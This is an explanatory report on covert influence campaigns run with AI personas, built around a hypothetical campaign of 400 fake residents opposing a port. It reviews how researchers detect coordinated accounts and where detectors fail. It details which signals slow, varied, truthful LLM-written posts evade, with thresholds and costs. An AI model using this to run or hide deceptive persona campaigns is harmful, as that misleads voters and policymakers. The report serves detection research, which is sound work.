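On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and most when all the agents disagreed with them. The differences between versions were smaller and less consistent on questions of values. A campaign built from facts about dredging and traffic would therefore address the kind of question on which apparent agreement seems to matter most. In the version where agents gradually changed sides, participants became more confident late in the conversation. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added anything new.

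The experiment's main measure of opinion change counted movement in either direction, and participants did not consistently move towards the agents' position. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. Personas with different styles might avoid that suspicion, but a resident who came to suspect that 400 neighbours were fake might react just as strongly. The experiment lasted about half an hour and involved AI agents in a chat, so it can't show how months of apparent agreement among neighbours would affect people's views.

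### Small shifts in a whole electorate

As with the vaccine stories on Facebook, the total effect combines reach with persuasion:

change in overall support = share of voters reached × average change among them

If a campaign reaches a fifth of voters and moves them by 1 point, overall support changes by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points.

| Average change among those reached | 5% of voters reached | 20% reached | 60% reached |
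|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 points | 0.25 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 21 points | 1.05 | 4.2 | 12.6 |

The 21-point row uses the effect of the open conversation about basic income. An effect that large shows why results from survey experiments sound so alarming, but to come close to it, a covert campaign would have to get a large part of the electorate to sit through an argument.

Suppose the region holds a referendum on the port and 100,000 people vote. The campaign reaches 20,000 of them, and a net 1%, or 200 people, switch from supporting the port to opposing it. Each switch cuts the port's lead by two votes, so the lead shrinks by 400. The campaign changes the result only if the port would otherwise have won by fewer than 400 votes, a margin of less than about 50.2% to 49.8%.

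The agents would cost $38,880, or $194 per switched vote, before accounts and supervision. A sponsor with a large financial interest might consider that cheap, but couldn't know in advance whether the vote would be close enough for 200 people to matter. The estimate also assumes that nobody campaigns on the other side.

### Do small effects matter?

People who think such campaigns are a minor threat can point out that persuasion is consistently weaker outside experiments. Eady and colleagues found that a real covert operation had no meaningful effect, and Velez and colleagues found almost no effect from a chatbot that people used every week. These sceptics expect even smaller effects on polarising issues or in high-profile elections, where people have firmer views and hear from many other sources.

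The opposing argument is that average persuasion is the wrong measure, or at least incomplete. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can sometimes be as powerful as changing minds. The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta has warned about people getting a false sense of what is normal. In an interview published by Georgetown's McCourt School, she said that fake likes and shares make a position look more popular than it is and can crowd out genuine discussion.

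More recently, in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

The evidence supports the sceptics' narrow claim that a few scattered, covert messages don't change many people's opinions. It supports the other side on agenda-setting, although the clearest results come from real news outlets and sensational lies. The claim about norms is plausible but has the least direct evidence, because studying people who spend half an hour with three chatbots is a poor way to learn how a year among AI agents posing as their neighbours would affect them.

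In the port case, general public opinion may not decide the outcome. Linvill points out that an operation can target policymakers, who may mistake a distorted conversation for public opinion. If a regional council of 15 members were voting on the port, the campaign would need to change only a few votes. Four hundred fake residents who all seem worried about lorries might change those votes without persuading any real residents.

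## How do researchers detect coordinated accounts?

Researchers look for groups of accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. The standard method compares accounts in pairs, for example by the links they post, and builds a network from the most similar pairs. The best versions of this method are accurate on some known operations but no better than guessing on others. Nearly all the tests use networks that a platform had already caught. A positive result shows that accounts are coordinated but doesn't establish that they are fake.

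### From single accounts to groups

Researchers first tried to find individual bots, which are accounts run by software. Their programs scored how automated an account seemed based on its profile and activity. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) explains that researchers shifted their attention to groups of accounts because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with accounts run by people. An employee who types every post under a false name may get a low bot score, while a legitimate weather bot gets a high one.

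Comparing accounts can also reveal connections that no single account shows. If 40 residents link to page 212 of the port's planning documents and to the same three obscure articles, the overlap is worth investigating. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this reasoning assumes ordinary users' behaviour is at least partly unique.

### The standard method

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method and tried it on cases that included US elections, the Hong Kong protests and the Syrian civil war. With some variations, most later work follows the same steps:

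1. Choose a behavioral trace, such as the links, hashtags or images that accounts post.
2. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each link, and count how often each account posted each link.
3. Give more weight to rare links.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the strongest connections.
6. Extract clusters of connected accounts for people to review.

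The third step matters because two residents who both link to the main regional newspaper may have nothing else in common. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use the formula

weight = ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that posted the link. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 68 of them posted has a weight of 5, and one that 5,820 posted has a weight of 1. The program multiplies each count in the table by the link's weight.

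The usual measure of similarity between two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their rows:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *A* × length of *B*)

Here *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two accounts' weighted counts for the first link, and so on. The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The result is 0 if the accounts have no links in common and 1 if they post the same links in the same proportions.

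Suppose accounts A and B share two rare links, and each also posts one common link that the other doesn't:

| Account | Shared link 1 | Shared link 2 | A's own link | B's own link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The top of the fraction is 5 × 5 + 5 × 5 = 50. Each row has a length of √(25 + 25 + 1) = √51, so the similarity is 50/51, or 0.98. If the shared links are the common ones and the unshared links are rare, the similarity is 2/27, or 0.07. A simple count of shared links would be two in both cases.

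The fifth step discards almost all pairs of accounts, which number about 20 billion in a region with 200,000 social media users. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared 49,333 accounts by their retweets, hashtags, links, words and images. For each of these five traces, the researchers kept only the top 0.001% of similarity scores, which is at most about 12,000 connections. They then merged the five networks and examined each connected group by hand.

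Researchers usually choose similarity cut-offs arbitrarily, according to *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers. A cut-off that suits one dataset can be wrong for another, because similarity scores are distributed differently in each.

### Similarity that arises by chance

Very active accounts can look alike just because they post so much. Silva and colleagues therefore compare each pair's similarity with what chance would produce. The full method would be to randomly shuffle the table of who posted what, while keeping each account as active and each item as popular as before. They approximate this with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. The p-value is the share of random scores at least as high as the real one, so a small p-value means that chance rarely produces so much similarity.

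In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. The typical chance similarity rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 for accounts with 500, so even a score of 0.98 between two very busy accounts might be weak evidence of coordination.

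The same correction helps with less obvious traces. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) compares the apps that accounts use to post. Without the correction, huge numbers of unrelated accounts would look similar because they use the same popular app.

Silva and colleagues then multiply the p-values across traces and across each account's partners, so many weak coincidences can combine into strong evidence. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random organic one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

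The best version of the method averaged about 0.75 over nine operations, but its scores varied widely. It scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation, 0.97 on the Cuban one and 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it tended to rank the campaign's accounts as less suspicious than organic accounts. These scores cover only the accounts that left enough evidence to compare, which were about half of the operations' accounts overall and only 124 of 699 in a Chinese operation.

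### Sharing the same link within seconds

In a study of the 2018 and 2019 Italian elections, Fabio Giglietto and colleagues looked for groups that repeatedly shared the same links within a short time of each other. Many people may share a popular article, but they are unlikely to do so quickly and repeatedly "unless a consistent coordination exists", according to the reasoning quoted in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021).

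Mannocci and colleagues list time limits of ten seconds to a minute for studies of this type. If a program divides time into fixed one-minute windows, it won't match posts made at 12:00:55 and 12:01:05, even though they are only ten seconds apart. Starting a new window at every post avoids this problem.

Much of the early work on coordination had no list of known campaign accounts to test against, so researchers judged their results by inspecting the groups they found. The closest available accuracy figures are for a related trace, rapid retweets. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUC of only 0.53 with a ten-second limit and 0.62 with a one-minute limit.

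### Combining several traces

Luceri and colleagues tested five traces of coordination on operations that Twitter had attributed to China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. The data contained 49 million tweets. They first used cut-offs from earlier research, then chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these operations.

| Trace | Average AUC, earlier cut-offs | Average AUC, best cut-offs | Campaign accounts in the network, by country |
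|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid retweets | 0.53 | 0.62 | 11–71% |
| Same retweets | 0.55 | 0.69 | 58–94% |
| Same links | 0.61 | 0.72 | 44–94% |
| Same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 | 17–82% |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 | 32–90% |

No single type of shared activity worked well for detecting every group of accounts. Shared links connected 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while shared retweets connected 94% of the Cuban accounts and 59% of the Russian ones.

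Two changes improved the results. The first was to look for accounts with many well-connected partners instead of pairs with very high similarity, since a campaign account may slightly resemble dozens of others without closely resembling any of them. This change raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second was to combine the five networks, connecting two accounts if any trace connected them. The combined network contained 84% to 97% of each country's campaign accounts, and its average AUC was 0.83. It didn't beat the best single trace for every operation, but investigators don't know in advance which trace will be best. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes alternatives that keep more information, such as adding up weighted connections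 or storing each behaviour in a separate layer of the network.

Luceri and colleagues got their highest score, an average AUC of 0.94, by training a classifier on labelled accounts' positions in the combined network. When they pooled the data from all the countries, 95% of the accounts the classifier flagged belonged to a campaign, but it missed 30% of the campaign accounts.

A trained classifier may do worse on an operation unlike those it learned from. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, found that their classifier performed worse on unfamiliar campaigns and legitimate communities. The 0.94 is therefore better evidence that a classifier can find more members of a known campaign than that it can discover a new one.

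### How strong must the coordination be?

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out when a group is detectable at all. They test whether two accounts act on the same items closer together in time than chance would predict, then convert each p-value into a score:

score = −ln(p-value) − 1

The average score is 0 for pairs of independent accounts and higher for pairs of coordinated ones. A campaign is a small block of raised scores in a huge table of pairs. How easy it is to detect depends on the size of the group, the size of the population and the average score within the group.

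For a group as small as the port campaign, their practical tests work if the average score is above

√*n* / (*k* − 1)

where *n* is the number of accounts in the population and *k* is the number in the group. With 400 personas among 200,000 users, the threshold is 447/399, or 1.12. This corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.12 for pairs of personas, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts, so no pair needs to look very suspicious by itself. A group of 100 would need an average score of 4.5, or a typical p-value of about 0.004. The formula is an approximation for large populations and assumes that every pair of accounts has acted on some of the same items.

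In theory, combining four equally informative and independent traces would halve the threshold. Combining traces helped less with real operations, because most pairs of accounts left evidence in only one or two traces and different parts of an operation left different traces. Combined networks identified the campaign accounts less accurately than single traces with a strong signal. Combining traces therefore seems to help mainly by protecting researchers from choosing the wrong one.

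Iannucci and colleagues tested their method on 26 operations using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign with the share of campaign accounts that are flagged. Their best median score was 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts. The best earlier method scored 0.39. Both figures make the methods look better than they are, because the new method was given the number of campaign accounts to look for and the earlier ones were scored on whichever cluster best matched the campaign.

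The study also found that a tight cluster is poor evidence of a campaign. Under one definition of chance, 51 networks were too weak for detection according to the theory. The program still found an unusually dense group in 47 of them, but usually none of that group's members belonged to the campaign.

### Similar text and language models

Comparing the text of posts catches accounts that push the same message without sharing links or hashtags. Newer methods convert each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that reworded posts get similar numbers. In the test by Luceri and colleagues, text similarity was the weakest of the five traces. Even with the best cut-off, its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, perhaps because organic accounts that discuss the same events also write similar posts.

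Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted campaigns written by language models into real Telegram messages, then tried to detect them with embeddings, which can compare the meaning of messages across languages. This method found loud campaigns, including translated ones, but missed quiet ones.

Other methods use a language model to detect coordination. Mannocci and colleagues describe one that converts a network of retweets into text, adds similar examples and asks the model whether the network is a coordinated disinformation campaign. Another combines the text of accounts' posts with their similarity network to classify each account. These methods can use more evidence than a count of shared links, but they still need reliable examples for training or testing.

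### Following a campaign across platforms

Most studies look at a single platform, usually Twitter (now X). Mannocci and colleagues cite only ten that cover several. Organisers may run a campaign similarly on each platform or use each one for a different purpose. For example, they might plan a hate attack in private messaging groups and then flood a YouTube video with comments. The planning would show up as accounts joining the same groups, and the attack as synchronised comments, so a program that looked for only one of these signs would miss the other stage.

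Matching accounts across platforms is also difficult because a persona may use a different name on each one. One solution is to connect similar posts instead of accounts. Another method in the survey starts with known campaign accounts on one platform and uses their activity to find related accounts on a second. A third compares the language of hateful YouTube comments with that of Reddit and 4chan communities to identify which community organised an attack. Because there are so few studies and their goals differ so much, there is no cross-platform accuracy figure comparable to those for Twitter.

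### Where the labelled data come from

The accuracy figures from Luceri, Silva, Iannucci and their colleagues all depend on operations that Twitter had identified, removed and published. Luceri and colleagues note that Twitter never fully explained how it identified the accounts. If it mostly caught accounts with obvious synchronised behaviour, methods that detect it will score well, and nobody can measure how well they work on the operations Twitter missed.

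Iannucci and colleagues found signs of this bias. The simplest definitions of chance, which ignored people's daily routines and their reactions to viral posts, recovered the campaigns best. This suggests that the coordinated accounts in the data made little effort to match the timing of organic accounts.

The organic accounts used for comparison also have problems. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) assembled comparison data for 26 operations linked to 16 state actors. They searched for accounts that had used the same hashtags as a campaign on the same dates, then collected up to 100 of each account's posts from those dates. In total, they collected more than 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts.

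The campaign accounts' histories are complete and can span years, while many comparison accounts' histories cover only a few days. A classifier could learn to recognise this difference instead of coordination. Some comparison accounts may also belong to unlabelled spam networks, so correctly flagging them would count as a false positive. Updating the collection is difficult because Twitter closed the data service researchers had relied on.

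In a simulation, researchers know for certain which accounts are coordinated, but the background activity can be unrealistic. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated version of Telegram from the histories of 195 real channels. Every detector failed there because the simulated channels' posts were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones. Planting an artificial campaign in real data avoids this problem, but the data may already contain undiscovered campaigns.

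### Coordinated but genuine

Honest people coordinate too. Members of a residents' association might share the same planning documents within minutes of an email from their chair, and the standard method would link their accounts just as it links false personas. Mannocci and colleagues therefore treat detecting coordination as a separate task from establishing whether accounts are authentic.

In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally they didn't plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), because the teenagers did not use fake accounts or mislead Facebook's users. Hiding an identity is also not proof of bad intent, since some participants in the Arab Spring protests concealed theirs to escape government surveillance.

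Even comparisons between known operations can mislead researchers. Earlier studies suggested that operations from different states were coordinating with each other, but Iannucci and colleagues cite later research that compared these operations with organic accounts and found no statistical evidence of such coordination.

Once researchers have found a coordinated group, they most often use bot scores to judge whether its members are authentic, but a false account run by a person can pass this test. Some studies also check whether the accounts have similar usernames or were created at about the same time. These clues are suggestive but not conclusive, since a residents' association might ask its members to join a platform on the same day. Usually only the platform can see stronger evidence, such as 40 supposed neighbours logging in from one device.

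## Which signals remain when posts are true, varied and spread over months?

The main remaining signal is that many accounts lean the same way more than chance would predict. A slow, truthful, varied campaign weakens or removes the more familiar clues: repeated text, shared links, tight timing, an automated style and false claims. The remaining signal gets stronger every month, but researchers have to work out which accounts to combine before they can measure it, and honest groups produce it too.

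### Five assumptions

Searching for repeated text depends on fresh wording being hard to produce, and language models have made it easy for every campaign, truthful or not. But a truthful campaign has a limited number of facts to use and, unlike a dishonest one, cannot invent more. If the planning documents and local newspapers contain 60 unfavourable facts about the port, the campaign's 25,920 posts must repeat each fact 432 times on average, in different words.

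Searching for shared links works only if accounts link to the same unusual pages. The port campaign's personas can quote a figure without linking to its source, and shared links to popular pages are weak evidence. But the facts they quote still have sources, and obscure ones may connect some of the personas.

Slow posting most weakens detection methods that rely on tight timing. Each persona mentions the port about once every eight days, so two personas may use the same fact months apart. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested time limits from ten seconds to one day on reposts from 14 known operations. Short limits found highly synchronised accounts. Longer limits revealed slower coordination, but could also connect people who had independently reposted something popular. Linking these personas could take a limit of several months, which would also connect much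 of the region's population.

Bot detectors rely on automated accounts having a recognisable style, such as clumsy text, odd profiles or mechanical activity. Language models also make these signs less reliable, though test results differ on how much.

Finally, some methods look for false or manipulative content to decide which coordinated groups matter. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes work that searches coordinated groups for propaganda to identify the harmful ones. This kind of filter would detect little in the port campaign, because each post is accurate and could have come from an ordinary resident.

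Many real campaigns still behave as older detection methods assume. *Israel-Hamas War on X* found that coordinated accounts at the start of the war relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting, despite concerns that influence campaigns were becoming more sophisticated. Detectors for these patterns are therefore still worth running, but if they find nothing, that is weak evidence that there is no slow campaign.

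### What older bot detectors lose

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested bot detectors on accounts run by a language model. They collected a year of posts and comments by 1,907 real people on six Reddit news forums, then added 1,000 simulated bots that used GPT-4o mini. The bots had to spread disinformation about subjects such as the war in Ukraine and hide it among ordinary discussion of world news. Qiao and colleagues matched the bots' activity statistics to those of real users and let the model choose what to reply to.

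They then trained and tested 11 existing detection methods on these accounts and on five older datasets. The table gives the accuracy of four of the methods.

| What the detector uses | Cresci-15 (older Twitter bots) | TwiBot-20 (Twitter bots) | BotSim-24 (language-model bots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity statistics | 97.0% | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Text | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Text and activity statistics | 95.1% | 85.1% | 67.6% |
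| Network of interactions | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

In BotSim-24, 66% of the accounts belonged to people, so labeling every account human would have been 66% accurate. The text detector was less accurate than that, and the detector that used both text and activity statistics was barely more accurate. The detectors were trained on other bots from the same simulation, so unfamiliarity with such bots doesn't explain their poor accuracy.

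The network detector's good result is partly an artefact of the simulation. The real people had written everything before it began, so none of them ever replied to a bot, and a program could learn to spot accounts that no human answered. In a real campaign, convincing personas would get replies from real residents. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the connections to imitate such replies, accuracy fell at first.

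*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a newer detector, did far better on the same bots, reaching 97.5% accuracy by combining profiles, activity and posts. But profile information alone gave 99% accuracy, compared with 80% for posts and 55% for patterns of activity. The detector probably learned some giveaway in the simulated profiles that might not exist in profiles made by somebody else.

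*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) also found that an account's record was more useful than its text for detecting bots. On 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, features such as account age and follower counts gave an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for text (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Rewriting the bots' posts to resemble human ones weakened the text detector but barely affected the one based on account features.

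In Katyal's data, 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, but only 1% of the bots did. The test therefore compared bots with unusually prominent people, and ordinary residents would be harder to tell apart from personas. Katyal also accepts that bots with a long history, built up patiently, will defeat features that depend on account age.

Coordination can remain visible even when the text looks human. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The accounts formed a dense cluster by replying to and retweeting each other, and these patterns made them detectable even though AI-text detectors failed. But according to Qiao and colleagues, the researchers first found the accounts because some of their tweets accidentally revealed what they were. The study might therefore have missed a more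 careful network.

### Hidden campaigns among real Telegram channels

TeleTwin is the most direct test of the assumptions about coordination. Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted artificial campaigns into real Telegram messages from June and July 2025. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels among up to 195 real ones. Each invented channel imitated the voice of a real channel and published ten ordinary posts a day, plus either one or four posts that pushed the campaign's message. These messages were fictional, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers generated 20 kinds of campaign, three times each.

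| What the detector looks for | AUC when the campaign fits the assumption | AUC when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for reworded posts |
| Posts at nearly the same time | 0.95–0.97 for posts within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 for posts spread over six hours |
| The same link within an hour | Perfect for posts with a shared link | Uninformative without one |
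| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague messages |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 for four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 for one vague post a day |

Comparing meaning was the only method that held up against rewording, delays and translation. It also scored well on quiet campaigns, but an analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious would have found, on average, only one campaign channel if those channels had simply reworded the message, and 0.3 if each had restated it in its own voice. The real channels that most resembled each other ranked higher.

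The port campaign is quieter than TeleTwin's quiet campaigns. Its subject takes up 4% of each persona's posts instead of 9%, and each persona posts about it an eighth as often. But it has 400 accounts instead of ten and runs for 540 days instead of 14. The detector compared only posts made within six hours of each other, so the experiment can't show how much a longer record would help.

### Looking for missing facts

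Software that looks for cherry-picking examines what a text leaves out. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, built a program for news stories that works in four steps:

1. Collect articles about the same event from outlets with different political leanings.
2. Split the articles into sentences.
3. Judge whether each sentence is important, using another outlet's article as context.
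4. List the important sentences that are missing from each article.

The researchers trained and tested it on 82 controversial events, using importance ratings from ten people at a university. Their best model classified importance correctly 90% of the time. Labeling every sentence "important" would have been correct about 65% of the time.

The program can detect a missing fact only if that fact appears in other articles or documents it is given. For the port, somebody would have to supply the planning documents or balanced news coverage that included the jobs forecast. If every local outlet had overlooked the forecast, comparing their articles wouldn't reveal the omission.

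A two-sentence post omits nearly every important fact about the port, so checking posts one at a time would flag honest and dishonest accounts alike. The program would need to compare all of an account's posts with the full set of facts.

An omission can become striking over many posts. Suppose one in five organic posts about the port mentions jobs. An account that drew its posts at random from that mix would have about a one in nine chance of never mentioning jobs in ten posts, but only about a one in two million chance in 65 posts. A persona that never mentions jobs in eighteen months is therefore almost certainly not neutral, though a real opponent of the port may avoid the subject just as consistently.

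### Four hundred accounts among ten million

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when campaign accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has ten million accounts, 400 of which belong to the campaign. A detector that catches 90% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of organic accounts would flag 360 campaign accounts and about 10,000 organic ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
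|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 400 | 360 |
| Organic accounts | 9,999,600 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | About 10,360 |

Only 360 of the 10,360 flags (3.5%) are correct. If the platform removed every flagged account, it would silence about 28 real people for each persona.

The assumed false positive rate is also optimistic. Katyal's best detector based on account records caught 89% of the bots, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots. That share is higher than the earlier 3.5% because bots made up 43% of the data. The detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the human accounts. At that rate, there would be roughly 500,000 false alarms among ten million human accounts.

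Narrowing the search to the 200,000 users in the port's region would cut the original detector's false alarms to about 200, and 64% of its flags would be correct. Investigators would need to know which accounts claimed to be local, and would still have to examine about 560 flagged accounts by hand. A local newspaper or university might manage that, but nobody could properly investigate half a million accounts.

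### How evidence accumulates

The port campaign's volume works against it, because every post adds a little evidence. Organic accounts devote 2% of their posts to the port and personas devote 4%. After *n* posts, a persona has on average 0.02*n* more posts about the port than an organic account. An organic account's total also varies by luck, with a standard deviation of √(*n* × 0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14√*n*. The persona's excess, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

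0.02*n* / 0.14√*n* = √*n* / 7

Fewer than one in 100,000 organic accounts would reach a threshold of five standard deviations by luck. Reaching it requires 1,225 posts (√*n* = 35), which takes a single persona 408 days at three posts a day. The 400 personas together publish 1,200 posts a day, so they reach it in about one day.

Investigators don't know who the 400 are, but a rough guess can be almost as good as knowing. In this table, everybody posts three times a day.

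| Accounts combined | Posts needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One persona | 1,225 | 408 days |
| All 400 personas | 1,225 | 1 day |
| 2,000 accounts, including all 400 personas | 30,625 | 5 days |
| All 200,000 users in the region | 306 million | 510 days |

If the personas all joined the platform in the same month, the third row could represent everybody who joined that month. The personas would make up only a fifth of that group and raise its rate from 2% to 2.4%, which is still enough to notice within a week. In the last row, the campaign raises the region's rate by only 0.004 percentage points, and a single newspaper story about the port could easily raise it more.

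The hard step is therefore choosing which accounts to pool. Investigators need to choose them by a trait unrelated to the port, such as joining dates or unusual sources, and then test whether the group talks about the port more than average. If they instead picked the accounts that talk about it most, the group would be above average whether or not a campaign existed. If the personas share no other visible trait, the evidence remains scattered across accounts that each look slightly opinionated.

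The formulas of Iannucci and colleagues suggest that no test can reliably detect a campaign of 400 accounts among ten million if its average coordination score is below about 0.23. Above about 0.32, checking every possible group of 400 accounts would work, but there are far too many groups to check, since their number has more than 1,900 digits. The researchers' practical tests need a score of 7.9.

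In the 26 real operations that Iannucci and colleagues studied, the average score was between 0.37 and 3.43, depending on how they defined chance. A typical operation hidden among ten million accounts would therefore be detectable in principle, but would leave too little evidence for the practical tests. When networks fell short of what those tests need, the best method's median F1 score was at most 0.04 out of 1. Narrowing the population to the region's 200,000 users lowers the required score from 7.9 to the 1.12 calculated earlier, and some real operations score higher than that.

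A common goal can link accounts through their behaviour, even when their posts differ. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, 82% of re-shares by agents that knew only the goal were of teammates' posts. Personas that respond to the same instructions might also change subject together. If hundreds of accounts switched from complaining about dredging to complaining about lorries in the same fortnight, with no news to explain it, the timing would connect them even if no two posts matched. Because each account may look normal by itself, He and colleagues recommend looking for such evidence in groups and whole populations.

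Waiting for evidence risks acting too late, however. He and colleagues argue that detection must be nearly immediate, because opinions in their simulations settled within a few rounds and agents could then leave. If real opinions behaved the same way, investigators might have a strong case against the port campaign only after residents had made up their minds. But the experiments with real people give little sign that slow exposure changes opinions that quickly.

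### Honest groups leave the same trace

Suppose 400 people in the region work on fishing boats, and the port would close some of their fishing grounds. Like the personas, they devote 4% of their posts to the port, never mention the jobs forecast and become angrier when the council publishes a new document. They would also cross the five-standard-deviation threshold in one day.

More posts make investigators more certain that a group is unusual, but don't show why. One-sidedness shows that people have an opinion or an interest, and both are normal in a political dispute. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* reports that attempts to distinguish authentic from inauthentic coordination have had only limited success.

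Real communities that act alike are also common. When Iannucci and colleagues combined all seven kinds of activity in their data, the group their method picked out was mostly ordinary comparison accounts, and typically only 4% to 22% of its members belonged to the operation.

False alarms are also more common in some communities than others. To catch 80% of the quietest TeleTwin campaign, the detector that compared meaning had to flag 17% of real channels. It flagged 30% of those with an alternative view of geopolitics and 29% of those that compile open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the detector that compared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels in the data. The bias depended on which channels were repeating the same news, so a moderator couldn't correct it by adjusting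 for one political side.

Activists are especially exposed to this error, because they repeat agreed arguments and post more when a decision is near. A platform that acted on these signals alone could silence the real opponents of the port while claiming to protect local debate.

Successful persuasion makes it harder to tell ordinary accounts from the campaign's. In TeleTwin's simulated version of Telegram, some ordinary channels began to repeat the campaign's message in their own words. In each of the two runs with a reworded message, the detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels, and 11 of them had done this. A resident who sincerely passed on the lorry forecast from a persona's post would also look more like a member of the campaign.

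Evidence of deception has to come from outside the group's opinions, such as from checking whether its members exist. A fishing crew has boats, and a reporter can meet its members and the employers and neighbours who know them. If a reporter contacted 20 accounts from a suspicious group and nobody could confirm that any of the owners existed, that would be much stronger evidence than another thousand complaints about lorries. It still wouldn't be proof, because some real people have good reasons to stay anonymous.

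### Less data for outside researchers

Detecting these signals requires a long, nearly complete record of public posts, which has become harder to get. Researchers lost Twitter's research data service, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, but that doesn't restore open access for everyone who used to do this work.

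Access to posts is only part of what researchers need. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from public Telegram channels through its official service, but Telegram publishes no data about campaigns it has removed, which is one reason they had to invent their own campaigns. For Twitter, a large collection of labelled accounts called TwiBot-20 does exist, but Katyal could not complete the application for the full version in time. The public sample contained only 100 accounts and no labels.

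Partial data hurts comparisons between pairs of accounts much more than it hurts tests on a known group. If researchers could see a random 1% of posts, they would receive about 12 of the personas' 1,200 daily posts. Showing that a known group of 400 talked too much about the port would then take 102 days instead of one, which is still possible within eighteen months. But the sample would contain both posts from only one in 10,000 matching pairs, so researchers would lose most of the evidence they need to decide which accounts to pool.

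Iannucci and colleagues had a version of this problem. Their data included only a sample of the organic accounts that had discussed the same subjects as each operation, which meant that many links and posts seemed to have exactly two users. One of their four definitions of chance compares the timing of two accounts with everyone else's reactions to the same item. Under that definition, they found no measurable coordination in half of the networks, because the data contained no other reactions to compare with.

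## What can platforms and AI companies see that outside researchers cannot?

Platforms see how people open accounts, log in and pay for ads, and AI companies see what customers ask their models to do. This evidence is useful whether a campaign's posts are true or false, and it helped expose many of the operations companies described in 2026. But many of the published clues were mistakes a patient operator might not make, and companies can't tell from the networks they caught how many they missed.

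### What platforms see

Outside researchers mostly work from posts and public profiles. A platform also has private records that can connect accounts, though most of these connections can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What might connect the port campaign's personas | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Account creation | Hundreds of accounts opened in the same few weeks | A local event attracted new users |
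| Devices | Dozens of accounts log in from one computer | It is in a public library |
| Network addresses | People who claim to live in different towns share an internet connection | They work in the same office |
| Recovery details | Several accounts list the same backup email address | One person manages a family's accounts |
| Payments | One card pays for ads on several Pages | An agency has several clients |
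| Web hosting | Several "independent" websites run from one hosting account | The same designer built them |

None of these signals depends on what the accounts post. Forty supposed neighbours who share a phone are equally suspicious whether they quote the real lorry forecast or an invented one.

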